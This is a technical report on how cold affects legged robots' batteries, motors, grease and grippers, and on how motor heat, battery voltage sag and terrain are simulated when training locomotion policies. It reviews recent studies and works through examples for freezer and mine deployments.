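A simple model of a battery is a fixed voltage $V_0$ with a resistance $R_b$ in series. When the robot draws a current $I$, the voltage it gets is

$$V=V_0-IR_b$$

The lost voltage, $IR_b$, is the voltage sag. In a cold lithium-ion cell, ions move more slowly through the electrolyte and react more slowly at the electrodes, so the resistance $R_b$ rises. *Cell Behavior at Low Temperatures and the Importance of Preconditioning* (Hackmann, Miller and colleagues, 2022) reports that resistance at −20 °C is five times its room-temperature value and that capacity falls by up to 50%. Battery University's *Discharging at High and Low Temperatures* gives a similar rule of thumb, that most batteries perform at about half their normal level at −20 °C.

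Much of the capacity a battery seems to lose in the cold is still in the cell. A robot's electronics disconnect the battery when its voltage falls to a set limit. In the cold, the voltage drops more under load, so it reaches that limit while plenty of charge remains. The battery can run longer after it warms up, or if the robot moves more gently.

A single resistance value doesn't show how the voltage sag develops over time. *Two and Three-Electrode Impedance Studies on 18650 Li-Ion Cells*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, reports tests on cells between 35 and −40 °C. As the cells cooled, the ohmic resistance, which causes an instant drop in voltage, hardly changed, but the total impedance, which includes slower effects at the electrodes, rose about tenfold. A developer who tests a cold battery with a very short pulse of current could conclude that the cold has little effect, and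 then see the robot lose power on a long ramp. The test pulses should last as long as the robot's periods of high power demand.

The Sandia researchers attribute most of the rise to the cathode, while Hackmann and colleagues attribute it mainly to the anode and the electrolyte, especially in fast charging. They may disagree because cells differ in chemistry and age. The disagreement is a good reason to test the robot's own battery pack instead of using a multiplier from other cells.

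A working battery warms itself somewhat, because its resistance turns part of the current into heat, so it performs worst soon after a long idle period in the cold. Cold limits charging more than discharging. According to Battery University, some special lithium-ion cells can deliver a reduced current at −40 °C but cannot be charged at that temperature. The company should put the charging station on the dock or heat the battery before charging it.

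A motor's copper windings lose about 0.39% of their resistance for each degree of cooling from 20 °C, so at −25 °C they have about 18% less resistance and waste less voltage. This partly offsets the weaker battery, at least until the motor heats up.

### One joint at 20 °C and at −25 °C

The table shows how these effects combine in a knee joint of the company's four-legged robot. The numbers are invented unless the last column gives another basis. The battery and friction multipliers come from measurements at −20 °C, so they probably understate the effect at −25 °C.

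| Quantity | At 20 °C | At −25 °C | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage at rest | 48 V | 48 V | Assumed |
| Current drawn by the whole robot | 20 A | 20 A | Assumed |
| Battery resistance | 0.1 Ω | 0.5 Ω | First value assumed, then a fivefold rise |
| Battery voltage under load | 46 V | 38 V | Calculated |
| Winding resistance | 0.50 Ω | 0.41 Ω | First value assumed, then 18% lower |
| Motor torque per ampere | 0.1 Nm | 0.1 Nm | Assumed |
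| Limit on motor current | 20 A | 20 A | Assumed |
| Gear ratio | 40 | 40 | Assumed |
| Friction at the motor, low-temperature grease | 0.2 Nm | 0.3 Nm | First value assumed, then 1.5 times higher |
| Friction at the motor, ordinary grease | 0.2 Nm | 1.0 Nm | First value assumed, then five times higher |

A spinning motor also acts as a generator and produces a voltage that opposes the battery. With motor speed $\omega$, winding resistance $R_w$ and a constant $k$ that equals the torque per ampere, the largest current the battery can drive is

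$$I_{\max}=\frac{V-k\omega}{R_w}$$

unless the current limit is lower. The torque left at the joint is $N(kI-\tau_f)$, where $N$ is the gear ratio and $\tau_f$ is the friction at the motor. (The calculation treats the motor as a simple direct-current motor, and friction as the same at all speeds.)

Suppose the robot slips and has to swing the knee at 8 radians per second, an assumed speed, to catch itself. The motor then turns at 320 radians per second and generates 32 V. At 20 °C the battery could drive 28 A, so the 20 A limit applies, and the motor produces 2.0 Nm. Friction takes 0.2 Nm, and the gear turns the remaining 1.8 Nm into 72 Nm at the joint. At −25 °C only 6 V is left to drive current, so the motor draws 14.6 A and produces 1.46 Nm. After friction and gearing, 46 Nm reaches the joint with low-temperature grease and 18 Nm with ordinary grease.

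| Torque left at the joint | 20 °C | −25 °C, low-temperature grease | −25 °C, ordinary grease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 72 Nm | 68 Nm | 40 Nm |
| Quick step at 8 radians per second | 72 Nm | 46 Nm | 18 Nm |

In a slow push, the motor generates little voltage of its own, so even the cold battery can supply the full 20 A and only the grease weakens the push. A robot could therefore walk slowly around the freezer and pass a simple test, yet still be too weak for the quick step needed to prevent a fall. Lowering the simulated torque limit by a fixed percentage would not reproduce this weakness, because the loss depends on speed.

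The result is also sensitive to the battery's resistance. If it rose tenfold instead of fivefold, the battery's voltage at 20 A would be 28 V, less than the 32 V that the motor generates, so the motor could not drive the leg at that speed. In practice the robot would draw less current and move more slowly, but it might still fall.

### Rubber pads, suction cups and seals

Rubber stiffens as it cools, so a gripper pad follows the small bumps of a carton less closely and touches less of its surface. However, cold rubber doesn't always grip worse. *Sliding Friction of Hard Sliders on Rubber* (2025) reports that friction between hard sliders and lubricated rubber at −20 and −40 °C was well above the theoretical prediction. The proposed explanation is that stiffer rubber raises the contact pressure, which lets tiny peaks on the surfaces break through the lubricant. Friction was still lower than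 expected for dry surfaces. The company can't take a friction coefficient from these tests because its grippers press a soft pad against a frosted carton, and the frost may crumble or melt.

To hold a carton of mass $m$, each pad of a two-sided gripper must press with a force of at least $mg/(2\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If frost lowered the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2, the force needed to hold a 10 kg carton would rise from 98 N to 245 N, which may crush the box.

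Suction cups fail by leaking. A cold, stiff lip leaves gaps around grains of frost, and air flows in. A cup's lifting force is at most $\Delta p\,A$, the difference in air pressure times the area under the cup. Assuming a cup 50 mm across and a pressure difference of 60 kPa, that is about 118 N, and a leak that halves the pressure difference halves the force. A pressure sensor in the vacuum line can detect the leak before the robot lifts anything, whereas with a gripper pad there is often no warning until the carton slides.

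Published tests on frosted packaging seem scarce, so the company should run its own. It could leave the gripper in the freezer overnight, pick up real cartons at several stages of frosting, and record the pulling force at which each one slips. Warm gripper pads would give misleading results because they are softer and can melt the frost.

A rubber seal stiffened by cold drags on the shaft it surrounds, adding friction that the TwinSpin measurements exclude. It may also follow the shaft less closely and let in moisture, so ANYmal C's sealing grade needs checking at −25 °C, well below the robot's stated range. Silicone seals generally stay flexible at lower temperatures than common nitrile ones. In gears that combine steel bearings with ceramic balls, Roberts and colleagues expect higher internal stresses below room temperature because the two materials shrink by different amounts.

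### Keeping the robot warm instead

A company could avoid much of this by keeping the robot's gears and battery warm. If heaters and insulation hold them at 15 °C, the joints behave almost like those of the ordinary robot the policy was trained on. The engineers in the TwinSpin test recommend preheating a gear that has to use thick grease and checking the grease's temperature before starting.

A battery heater can preserve more energy than it uses. Suppose a 480 Wh battery would lose half its capacity in the cold. A 40 W heater running through a two-hour shift would use 80 Wh and could preserve 240 Wh. These figures are invented, and a real robot may also need heat in its joints, but the example shows why a heater can lengthen a shift.

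Moving the joints before work also warms them through friction. In Bauer and colleagues' tests, steady turning without a load heated the grease from about 20 °C to 50 °C. At one speed, the housing stayed about 10 °C cooler than the grease for most of the run, so a thermometer on the outside of a joint can read too low. A warm-up routine should begin slowly, since the grease is thickest at the start.

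The best-known demonstration of a robot protected against the cold is a walk by the G1, a humanoid about 1.3 m tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. heise online's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 trudges through ice and snow at -47.4 °C* reports that the G1 walked through a snowfield in Xinjiang in air as cold as −47.4 °C. It navigated by satellite and took 130,000 steps without a failure, tracing the Winter Olympics logo over an area of 186 by 100 m. It wore a thermal jacket and had plastic covers over its sensitive joints, insulation around its batteries and plastic film on its feet and lower legs.

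The walk is good evidence that a G1 with this protection can keep going for a long time in very cold air. We can learn little from it about how cold joints perform, because the jacket and covers were there to keep the joints warm, and heise online gives no temperatures for the motors, grease or batteries. Even at three steps per second, 130,000 steps take about 12 hours, or six battery charges if each lasts two hours, as heise online reports. The team presumably swapped batteries along the way, and the fresh ones may have come from somewhere warm.

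The walk was also publicity. eHangzhou's *CMG features robot in promo for 2026 Milano Cortina Winter Olympics* (2026) describes the footage as part of a promotional video by China Media Group, a state broadcaster. Unitree released its own version on February 2 with "World's First" in the title, according to Asia Business Daily's *Successful 130,000-step autonomous walk on a -47.4-degree snowfield*. We can't tell from one successful filmed walk how many attempts failed, or how the robot would have done without its jacket. Open snow is also unlike a smooth, frosted floor where a robot stands idle between jobs.

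Another modified G1, named Pemba, reached the top of Chimborazo, a volcano in Ecuador about 6,200 m high, in June 2026. Ziniu News' *基于宇树G1改装，人形机器人首次登顶6200米以上高峰* (2026) reports that the robot's developers gave it a climbing jacket, leg covers, spiked shoes and a heat-management system to stop the battery failing in the cold. It walked by itself on slopes gentler than 30°, and people carried it over steep or difficult ground, partly to save its battery. The climb lends some support to using thermal protection, but the robot spent less time under load because people carried it part of the way.

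Robots can also overheat, and insulation increases that risk. InternetUA's *Випробування для техніки. Робот Unitree G1 перегрівся під час сходження на гору* (2026) reports that a G1 overheated on November 2, 2026, while climbing a route of more than 3,100 steps on Mount Tai in China, and that the organisers took it down on a stretcher. Unitree suggested that the robot, a research prototype, might have entered without proper tuning, and did not say which part overheated. A jacket adds to the danger because it keeps working joints a certain number of degrees above the surrounding air. If a joint gives off 10 W and each watt raises its temperature by 4 °C (both assumed), it settles at 15 °C in the freezer but at 51 °C on an 11 °C loading dock. If the joint stops working in the freezer and has no heater, it eventually cools to the freezer's temperature of −25 °C.

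Warming the robot doesn't remove ice from the floor, and warm feet or gripper pads may melt frost into water that freezes again. But a robot that stays warm is less likely to collect condensation when it moves to the dock.

For a freezer, the company should probably start with low-temperature grease and a heated battery, since these help every policy it might load onto the robot. It still has to plan for a heater failing or the robot standing switched off all night. It could train the policy to handle weak batteries and stiff joints. Blocking the robot from walking until its battery and joints are warm enough is simpler, but that doesn't help if the heater fails halfway down an aisle. The policy then needs enough training in the cold to stop safely or walk slowly out.

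## How are heat, cold and battery charge simulated in training?

Developers simulate heat and battery charge by running a few extra equations alongside the simulator's ordinary physics to track each motor's temperature and the drop in the battery's voltage. Several research groups have trained legged robots this way since late 2025, mostly to stop motors overheating. Their methods only partly apply in a freezer, where cold air cools the motors but also stiffens the joints and weakens the battery.

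### The heat equation for one motor

Current heats a motor's copper windings at a rate of $I^2R_w$, where $I$ is the current and $R_w$ is the resistance of the windings. The motor stores some of this heat and loses the rest to the air. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, describe the balance with one equation:

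$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt}=I^2R_w-\frac{T-T_a}{R_{th}}$$

Here $T$ is the motor's temperature and $T_a$ is the temperature of the surrounding air. The heat capacity $C$ is the energy needed to warm the motor by one degree. The thermal resistance $R_{th}$ is how many degrees warmer than the air the motor must be to lose one watt of heat. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat.

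A motor under a steady load warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. The left side of the equation is then zero, which gives the settled temperature:

$$T_\infty=T_a+R_{th}P,\qquad P=I^2R_w$$

The gap between the motor's temperature $T$ and $T_\infty$ shrinks exponentially. The time constant, $R_{th}C$, is the time the gap takes to shrink by 63%.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, worked out these properties for the Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. Each motor has a heat capacity of 421 J/°C. When the robot walks at 1 m/s, a front thigh motor loses 0.27 W to the air for each degree it is warmer than the air, so its thermal resistance is about 3.7 °C per watt. If that motor produced 10 W of heat and exchanged none with its neighbours, it would settle 37 °C above the air temperature, with a time constant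 of 26 minutes. Because the equation adds this rise to the air temperature, the motor would settle at 57 °C in a 20 °C room and at 12 °C in a −25 °C freezer.

That result assumes the same heat output in both places, but cold copper has less resistance, so the same torque produces less heat in the freezer. With this effect included, a motor that produces 10 W when its windings are at 25 °C settles at about 62 °C in the room and 10 °C in the freezer, a difference of 53 °C. Thick grease increases the heat because the motor needs more current to turn the gear.

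The difference matters most on a long climb. At 15 W, the same motor would settle at about 86 °C in a 30 °C mine, which is roughly the temperature at which the Go2 shuts down, but at 31 °C in the freezer.

A developer without measurements can estimate a motor's heat capacity by multiplying its mass by its specific heat, as hanspeterschaub.info's *Module: motorThermal* suggests. For 0.9 kg of steel, that gives about 420 J/°C. Thermal resistance is harder to guess because it depends on the casing and airflow.

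### Thermal networks

The motors in a robot's leg sit close together and warm each other. A thermal network treats each motor as a store of heat linked to its neighbours and to the air. For motor $i$,

$$C_i\frac{dT_i}{dt}=P_i-\frac{T_i-T_a}{R_i}-\sum_j\frac{T_i-T_j}{R_{ij}}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the thermal resistance between motors $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ now includes heat from friction and electronics. Qian and colleagues use a network of 14 nodes for Unitree's A1, an older four-legged robot: twelve motors, the onboard computer and the surroundings. Ségas and colleagues use twelve motors and the body. In their network, neighbouring calf and thigh motors exchange 0.335 W per degree of difference, while a front thigh motor on a standing robot loses only 0.18 W per degree to the air. A simulator that left out this link would put too much heat in one motor and too little in the other.

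The 45 °C rule still holds in a network, because if the air and every part of the robot become 45 °C colder, the temperature differences stay the same, and so do the heat flows. The rule holds only if air movement is similar at both sites, and a freezer's fans could cool the joints further.

Temperature logs alone can't determine all the numbers in a thermal network. If a developer doubles every heat capacity, every heat source and the rate at which heat crosses every link, the simulated temperatures don't change. Ségas and colleagues therefore measured electrical power first. The robot drew 44 W with its joints limp, whereas a fit to temperatures alone gave 18 W. They then fitted the network to two runs of over four hours each on one robot. Its typical error averaged less than 1 °C across 21 other runs, which included a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kg.

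The endurance tests took place in rooms between 22 and 27 °C. The network's friction term depends on joint speed but not on temperature, so its heat estimate would be wrong for a joint full of cold grease. A developer could keep most of the network for a robot working in a freezer but would need to measure friction again.

### Why heat is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning works best when the reward follows soon after the action that earned it, but motor temperature changes far too slowly for that. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 W in one motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, a common length for a training episode. If the robot kept going, the increase would eventually reach about 20 °C. Within one episode, a reward based on temperature would therefore be almost the same for an inefficient gait as for an efficient one.

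Longer episodes wouldn't solve this by themselves, because learning algorithms give less weight to later rewards. With a typical discount of 1% per step and 50 steps per second, a reward that comes 20 seconds after an action counts about 0.004% as much as an immediate one.

*Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) left temperature out of training partly for this reason. The robot has wheels on its feet, and under the manufacturer's controller its legs slowly spread apart as it rolled and the hip motors overheated. The team rewarded smoother movements and an even spread of effort across the legs, and the robot learned to lift its feet regularly as it rolled, which brought the legs back under the body. In a test at about 28 °C, the hottest motor levelled off near 60 °C. Under the manufacturer's controller, it reached 84 °C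 after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. The new gait produced about 15% more squared torque in total, but only 40% as much at the hips. Because a robot stops when its hottest motor reaches the limit, spreading heat across the motors can matter more than reducing the total.

The field runs show how easily weather can distort a comparison between controllers. The manufacturer's controller overheated twice in October, at 25 to 27 °C. The new policy finished all six runs in December, at 7 to 13 °C, with peak motor temperatures between 51 and 68 °C. In October those peaks might have been 12 to 20 °C higher, which would put the highest close to the shutdown temperature. The test at 28 °C is much better evidence that the gait itself helped.

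### Penalizing motors that heat up near their limit

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, put heat directly into the reward. They built a robot of the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, whose heavy head rests on small neck motors under a costume. The motors often overheated in early experiments. The team simulated their temperatures with a version of the single-motor equation, gave the temperatures to the policy, and penalized any motor that broke this condition:

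$$\frac{dT}{dt}\le\gamma\,(T_{\max}-T)$$

The condition limits how fast a motor may warm up, and the limit tightens as the motor approaches its maximum temperature $T_{\max}$. If $\gamma$ were 0.01 per second (an invented value), a motor 5 °C below its maximum could warm by at most 0.05 °C per second. A motor at its maximum would have to stop warming, and one 5 °C above it would have to cool by at least 0.05 °C per second. The rate of warming responds to torque at once, so the policy gets a useful signal even when the temperature barely changes.

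Qian and colleagues adapted this reward to a walking robot and combined it with their thermal network. They set the maximum at 60 °C and drew the ambient temperature from 0 to 35 °C. Motors started each 20-second episode at up to 70 °C, so that the policy often experienced overheating. The lowest starting temperature is 35 °C in the paper's list of settings but 25 °C in its text. They also added steady pushes and payloads of up to 4 kg, because an unloaded robot's motors rarely get hot enough. The policy received all twelve motor temperatures along with its usual inputs.

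The team then tested a real A1 carrying 3 kg at 1 m/s on flat ground. With a policy trained without the temperature reward, the front-left knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes. With the new policy, every motor stayed below 60 °C and the robot walked until its battery was empty, which the paper reports as over 27 minutes in one place and over 26 in another. The paper shows one run for each policy, and the team couldn't match the starting temperatures outdoors. Starting temperature probably can't explain a fourfold difference in walking time, but the exact gain is uncertain.

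Simulated tests suggest that the robot saved torque by taking more frequent steps, holding its body higher and pitching it more steeply, which let the same joint torque produce more upward force. It also walked this way when its motors were cool. Qian and colleagues report that these cautious postures limit the robot on steep slopes and stairs, which makes the policy a poor fit for the mine.

A more basic problem for the freezer is that ambient temperature in this simulator affects only how hot the motors get. If the company only extended the range from 0 down to −25 °C, colder episodes would be easier than warm ones, and the policy would never be trained with stiff joints or a weak battery.

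### Correcting the gait only when motors are hot

Several of the same researchers tried to remove the unnecessary caution. Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance with Residual Policy*, first trained a walking policy on rough ground, slopes and stairs with no temperature reward. They froze that policy and trained another, called a residual policy, to add corrections to its commands:

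$$\theta_{\text{target}}=\theta_0+a_{\text{walk}}+a_{\text{correction}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the robot's default pose, and the two $a$ terms are the outputs of the walking policy and the residual policy. Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures. One penalty discourages large corrections, and another discourages further warming in hot motors. The paper describes the heat penalty as almost zero in cool motors and rising exponentially above about 50 °C, although in the printed formula the penalty's weight is constant up to 60 °C.

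In simulation, with a 3 kg payload and motors that started at 30 °C, the robot crossed stairs and 20° slopes about as well with the corrected gait as with the original. With a single policy trained to handle both walking and heat, it fell or got stuck on the stairs. When the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70% of trials with the original policy and under 10% with corrections. But with corrections, the robot turned off its path to reduce the load in about 70% of trials on stairs and 45% on slopes. On a mine ramp, a robot that turns aside could be more dangerous than one that stops. The company would have to count these departures as failures, or have the robot rest before its motors get so hot.

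Outdoors, a real A1 carrying 3 kg finished a 650 m route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs in about 13 minutes, and its hottest motor stayed below 50 °C. With the uncorrected policy, a knee motor overheated after about 5 minutes, before the robot was halfway.

Wan and colleagues used the same ambient range as Qian and colleagues, 0 to 35 °C, and started the motors between 35 and 70 °C. A robot left in the freezer overnight would report motor temperatures 60 °C below the lowest starting value in training, and nobody knows how the residual policy would respond. The company could train on colder readings or replace any reading below 35 °C with 35 °C before it reaches the policy. Replacing the readings is safe as far as overheating is concerned, but it removes information about the cold from the policy's input.

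### Penalizing the predicted settled temperature

Ségas and colleagues use no temperature inputs. At every simulated step, their program averages each joint's squared torque and speed over about a second and calculates the temperatures at which the motors would settle if the robot kept walking that way. It does this by setting every rate of change in the network to zero and solving 13 linear equations, which takes microseconds. The predicted temperatures change within one cycle of steps, so the learning algorithm can connect them to the gait.

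Their reward then penalizes the hottest motors. It converts each predicted temperature $T_{\infty,i}$ to a score $x_i$, which is 0 at or below 40 °C and 1 at 80 °C, and combines the twelve scores as

$$r_{\text{heat}}=\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}x_i^{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

The high power makes the result depend mainly on the largest score. If one motor would settle at 80 °C and the other eleven at 50 °C, the penalty is 0.88. If all twelve would settle at 52.5 °C, the penalty is only 0.31, even though the average temperature is the same for both gaits.

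The program uses the commanded speed instead of the measured speed, because air cools a moving robot and the policy might otherwise exploit that. It also assumes an air temperature of 30 °C throughout training.

In a test, a real Go2 walked at 1 m/s with 5 kg on its back. With a policy trained without the heat penalty, it shut down after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10.0 km, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the shutdown threshold. It also walked more upright and drew 142 W instead of 244 W. The room was 4 °C warmer for the new policy, which slightly reduced its measured advantage.

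Without a payload, the robot completed 47 laps of a factory circuit with stairs and ramps on one battery. With the comparison policy, it overheated after 25 laps. In simulation, the penalty increased errors in following the commanded speed on stairs by 18% to 19%. The simulation also underestimated the hottest settled temperature with 5 kg on the robot, predicting 4.6 °C less than the value calculated from the real gait.

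The 27 and 174 minutes come from different robots, batteries and payloads, so comparing them doesn't show which reward is better. Ségas and colleagues identify a weakness in rewards based on the rate of warming. The same gait warms a cold motor quickly but barely warms one near its steady temperature, so the score depends partly on the motor's temperature at the start of the episode. Their method avoids this but assumes the robot keeps walking in roughly the same way, so it may suit a long inspection round better than a job with a few short, hard efforts.

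Assuming 30 °C air in the freezer would make every predicted temperature about 55 °C too high, so the policy would limit torque to prevent overheating that is very unlikely to occur. The assumption is still reasonable if one policy has to work at both sites, because motors can overheat in the mine and drawing less power also helps a cold battery.

### Battery voltage

Voltage reacts to load within a fraction of a second, so a policy can learn about it in an ordinary episode. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, modeled voltage sag for a humanoid that jumps up to a set of monkey bars, swings along them and jumps down. In a recorded run the jump took 2.11 kW at its peak, and the battery fell to 34.7 V from a nominal 51 V. Their simulator makes four calculations at each step:

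1. It adds up the sizes of all the joint torques to get a total load $S$.
2. It finds the voltage that this load would eventually produce, $V^*=V_{\text{nom}}-k_{\text{sag}}S$, and keeps it between 30 and 51 V. The nominal voltage $V_{\text{nom}}$ is 51 V and $k_{\text{sag}}$ is 0.0375 V per Nm.
3. It moves the present voltage $V_t$ towards $V^*$ with a time constant $T_{\text{rec}}$ of 0.1 seconds:

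$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\frac{\Delta t}{T_{\text{rec}}}\,(V^*-V_t)$$

4. It multiplies each motor's greatest torque and top speed by $V/V_{\text{nom}}$.

For example, a total load of 300 Nm gives a $V^*$ of about 39.8 V. After a tenth of a second, the voltage falls to about 44 V. If the load continues, the torque and speed limits of every motor eventually drop to 78% of normal, even for motors under little load.

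The team tuned the model to logs of real jumps and penalized voltages below 40 V. Before they added the model, the jump drew enough current to cause a brownout, a drop in voltage that cuts power to the robot's electronics. With the model and the penalty, the robot had no brownouts in any hardware trial and completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15. The paper doesn't report how often brownouts happened before these changes, and it doesn't separate the model's effect from the penalty's.

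Torque only approximates the load on the battery. A robot hanging still from a bar needs large torques but draws much less power than one that is jumping, so a model tuned to jumps may exaggerate the sag when the robot is still. The team also multiplied $k_{\text{sag}}$ by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which covers modest differences between batteries but not the fivefold rise in resistance that Hackmann and colleagues report at −20 °C. With $k_{\text{sag}}$ five times as high, a load of 300 Nm would push $V^*$ below zero, and the simulator would hold it at 30 V. The simulated robot would then keep 59% of its torque limit when a real one might switch off. A simulation of freezer work should end the episode when the voltage reaches the battery's cut-off.

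Ongan and colleagues also simulate heat in the arms. Each joint has a number representing the temperature of its motor's windings, which heat up much faster than the whole motor. The number rises within about a second of heavy load and fades over about five seconds. The formula doesn't include ambient temperature, so the simulated heating is the same in the freezer and the mine.

*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (Singh and Makhabel, 2026) calculates motor currents directly for a two-legged robot 25 cm tall. Each motor's current follows the same formula as in the knee-joint example, and the battery voltage drops by 0.1 V for each ampere of the motors' combined current. At 7.4 V, each simulated motor can produce at most 0.963 Nm of torque. Under full load, the voltage falls to a fixed minimum of 6.0 V, which reduces the maximum torque by 19% to 0.781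 Nm.

In training, the battery voltage varied from 6.5 to 8.2 V to represent different levels of charge. To simulate cold, the developer needs to vary the battery's resistance as well. The policy was tested only in simulation, and the model may allow too much torque, since the real motor's maximum at 6 V is listed as 0.60 Nm.

To be selected in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026), a drone policy had to keep its simulated failure rate below 1% at each of three battery voltages (3.70, 3.95 and 4.20 V). The company could set the same kind of limit for cold and warm batteries. The paper also examines giving the policy a voltage reading.

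### Linking the effects of cold

The coldest air in these training runs is 0 °C, and a search found no published runs that included freezer temperatures, so the company would have to build its own model and test it on hardware. The table lists what the model needs to change, with friction and battery figures from the measurements described earlier.

| Quantity | Change when the air goes from 20 to −25 °C | Temperature that controls it |
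|---|---|---|
| Settled motor temperature | About 45 °C lower at the same heat output | Air |
| Winding resistance | About 18% lower if the motor is as cold as the air | Motor |
| Gear friction | About six times higher with ordinary grease, far less with low-temperature grease | Gear |
| Battery resistance | Five times higher or more | Battery |

These changes can improve some of the robot's abilities while weakening others. According to MuJoCo's notes on its motor model, heat limits the current a motor can sustain indefinitely, but the motor can briefly draw a peak current that is typically five to ten times higher. A Go2 thigh motor with a limit of 86 °C can be 66 °C warmer than a 20 °C room, but 111 °C warmer than the freezer. Heat grows with the square of torque, so the motor could sustain about 30% more torque in the freezer. But the quick step in the knee-joint example gets weaker there,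 so multiplying motor strength by one random number can't reproduce both changes.

Drawing each quantity separately makes the combined effects of cold too rare in training. Suppose a freezer puts friction, battery resistance and rubber grip each in the worst fifth of its range. All three will be that bad in only 0.8% of episodes if the simulator draws them independently, compared with 20% if one temperature sets all three.

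Still, the air temperature shouldn't set everything directly. A heated battery can be warm while the gears are cold, and a robot that has just come from the dock is warmer than one that stood in the freezer all night. It is better to give each part its own temperature and calculate the settings from those:

$$\tau_f=\tau_{20}\,g(T_{\text{gear}})\,\epsilon_f,\qquad R_b=R_{20}\,h(T_{\text{battery}})\,\epsilon_b$$

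Here $\tau_{20}$ and $R_{20}$ are the friction and battery resistance at 20 °C, and $g$ and $h$ are curves fitted to measurements of the company's own joints and batteries. The factors $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_b$ are random numbers, perhaps from 0.8 to 1.25, that allow for errors in the curves and differences between robots.

Temperatures barely change during a 20-second training episode, so the simulator can hold them fixed. The developer can run the thermal network once for a whole shift, including trips to the dock, and save the temperatures every minute. Each episode then starts from one set of saved temperatures.

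The next table gives a rough version for one joint starting at −25 °C. It uses the Go2 thigh motor from above, with a constant 10 W of heat and the gear assumed to be as warm as the motor. Friction comes from an Arrhenius curve through the TwinSpin measurements with ordinary grease.

| Minutes of walking | Joint temperature | Friction compared with 24 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 °C | 6.2 times |
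| 10 | −13 °C | 3.8 times |
| 30 | 0 °C | 2.2 times |
| 60 | 8 °C | 1.7 times |

The real joint would probably warm faster at first, because stiff grease makes the motor work harder. Even so, the robot is weakest in the first few minutes of a shift. Because those minutes are a small part of any shift, the developer should start a much larger share of training episodes in them than their length alone would give.

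The same calculation shows that reducing motor heat can increase joint friction in a freezer. If a gait halves the motor's heat to 5 W, the joint settles at about −6 °C instead of 12 °C, and its friction is roughly twice as high. A heat penalty designed for a warm mine may therefore leave the robot with stiffer joints in the cold. The company could vary the penalty with the site's air temperature, or use low-temperature grease, which makes the difference in friction much smaller.

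Some of the software already exists in MuJoCo, which added a simulated motor with optional heat and friction settings in version 3.7.0, according to URLab's *UMjDcMotorActuator*. The heat and friction settings are separate, so the developer would probably have to write code to link them. To check the finished model, the company could leave a robot in the freezer overnight, walk it slowly under supervision, and compare the recorded joint temperatures, motor currents and battery voltage with the simulated ones.

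## How is terrain simulated, from stairs and ice to snow and broken rock?

A developer simulating terrain has to describe the ground's shape, its grip and how far it gives way under a foot. Most training programs model the shape in some detail, reduce grip to a friction coefficient and treat the ground as rigid. This is adequate for a dry freezer floor, but it leaves out much of what makes ice, mud and loose rock difficult.

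### Generating the shape of the ground

Simulators usually store uneven ground as a height map, a grid with one height for each point. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Morisawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a map 10 m square with a point every 4 cm, or about 62,500 heights, to train a life-sized humanoid. At this spacing, stones much smaller than 4 cm disappear, and a vertical 20 cm step becomes a slope of about 79°. Because each point has only one height, a height map can't include an overhang or a tunnel roof. Developers who need those use a mesh of triangles instead.

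Programs generate most training terrain from a few numbers. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) set a pattern that recent work still follows. Its program made square tiles 8 m wide, of five types: flat ground, slopes, random roughness of about 10 cm, scattered blocks and stairs. The slopes and stairs form pyramids, so a robot that starts in the centre meets them whichever way it walks. All the tiles lie side by side in one large mesh that thousands of simulated robots share. To change a robot's terrain, the program moves the robot to another tile.

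A robot that begins on the hardest tiles falls too often to learn much. Rudin and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a rule that raises the difficulty as the policy improves. Each robot has a terrain type and a difficulty level. From the lowest level to the highest, slopes steepen from 0 to 25°, and stairs and blocks grow from 5 to 20 cm. For example, a robot commanded to walk at 0.3 m/s would cover 6 m in a 20-second episode. It moves up a level if it gets past the edge of its tile, 4 m from the centre, and down a level if it covers less than 3 m, half that distance. A robot that completes the top level restarts at a random one, so that training still includes easier ground.

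The levels also show which terrain is harder for the policy to learn. After 500 updates, the simulated ANYmal C robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, but many still struggled to climb stairs and get over blocks. After 1,000 updates, they had reached the top level on every type of terrain.

A curriculum changes the training distribution during training. By the end, Rudin and colleagues' robots are spread evenly over the terrain, so if every type has the same number of tiles, about a fifth of the robots are on stairs. The example mine has no stairs, so the company would do better to replace the stair tiles with ramps and rubble, and to keep a few blocks to represent kerbs and dropped equipment.

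*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very different terrain mix to train a humanoid that sprints at over 7 m/s. Half of the terrain has bumps of 0.5 to 3.5 cm, a fifth has low waves, and the rest has slopes with grades of 5% to 15% (up to about 8.5°). This mix suits a running track but would prepare a robot poorly for a mine.

The promotion rule has a weakness for judging safety because it measures only distance. A robot that stops safely after 1 m loses a level, just as one that falls after 1 m does. The level a robot reaches therefore can't replace separate counts of falls and stops.

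### Terrain that the policy has never met

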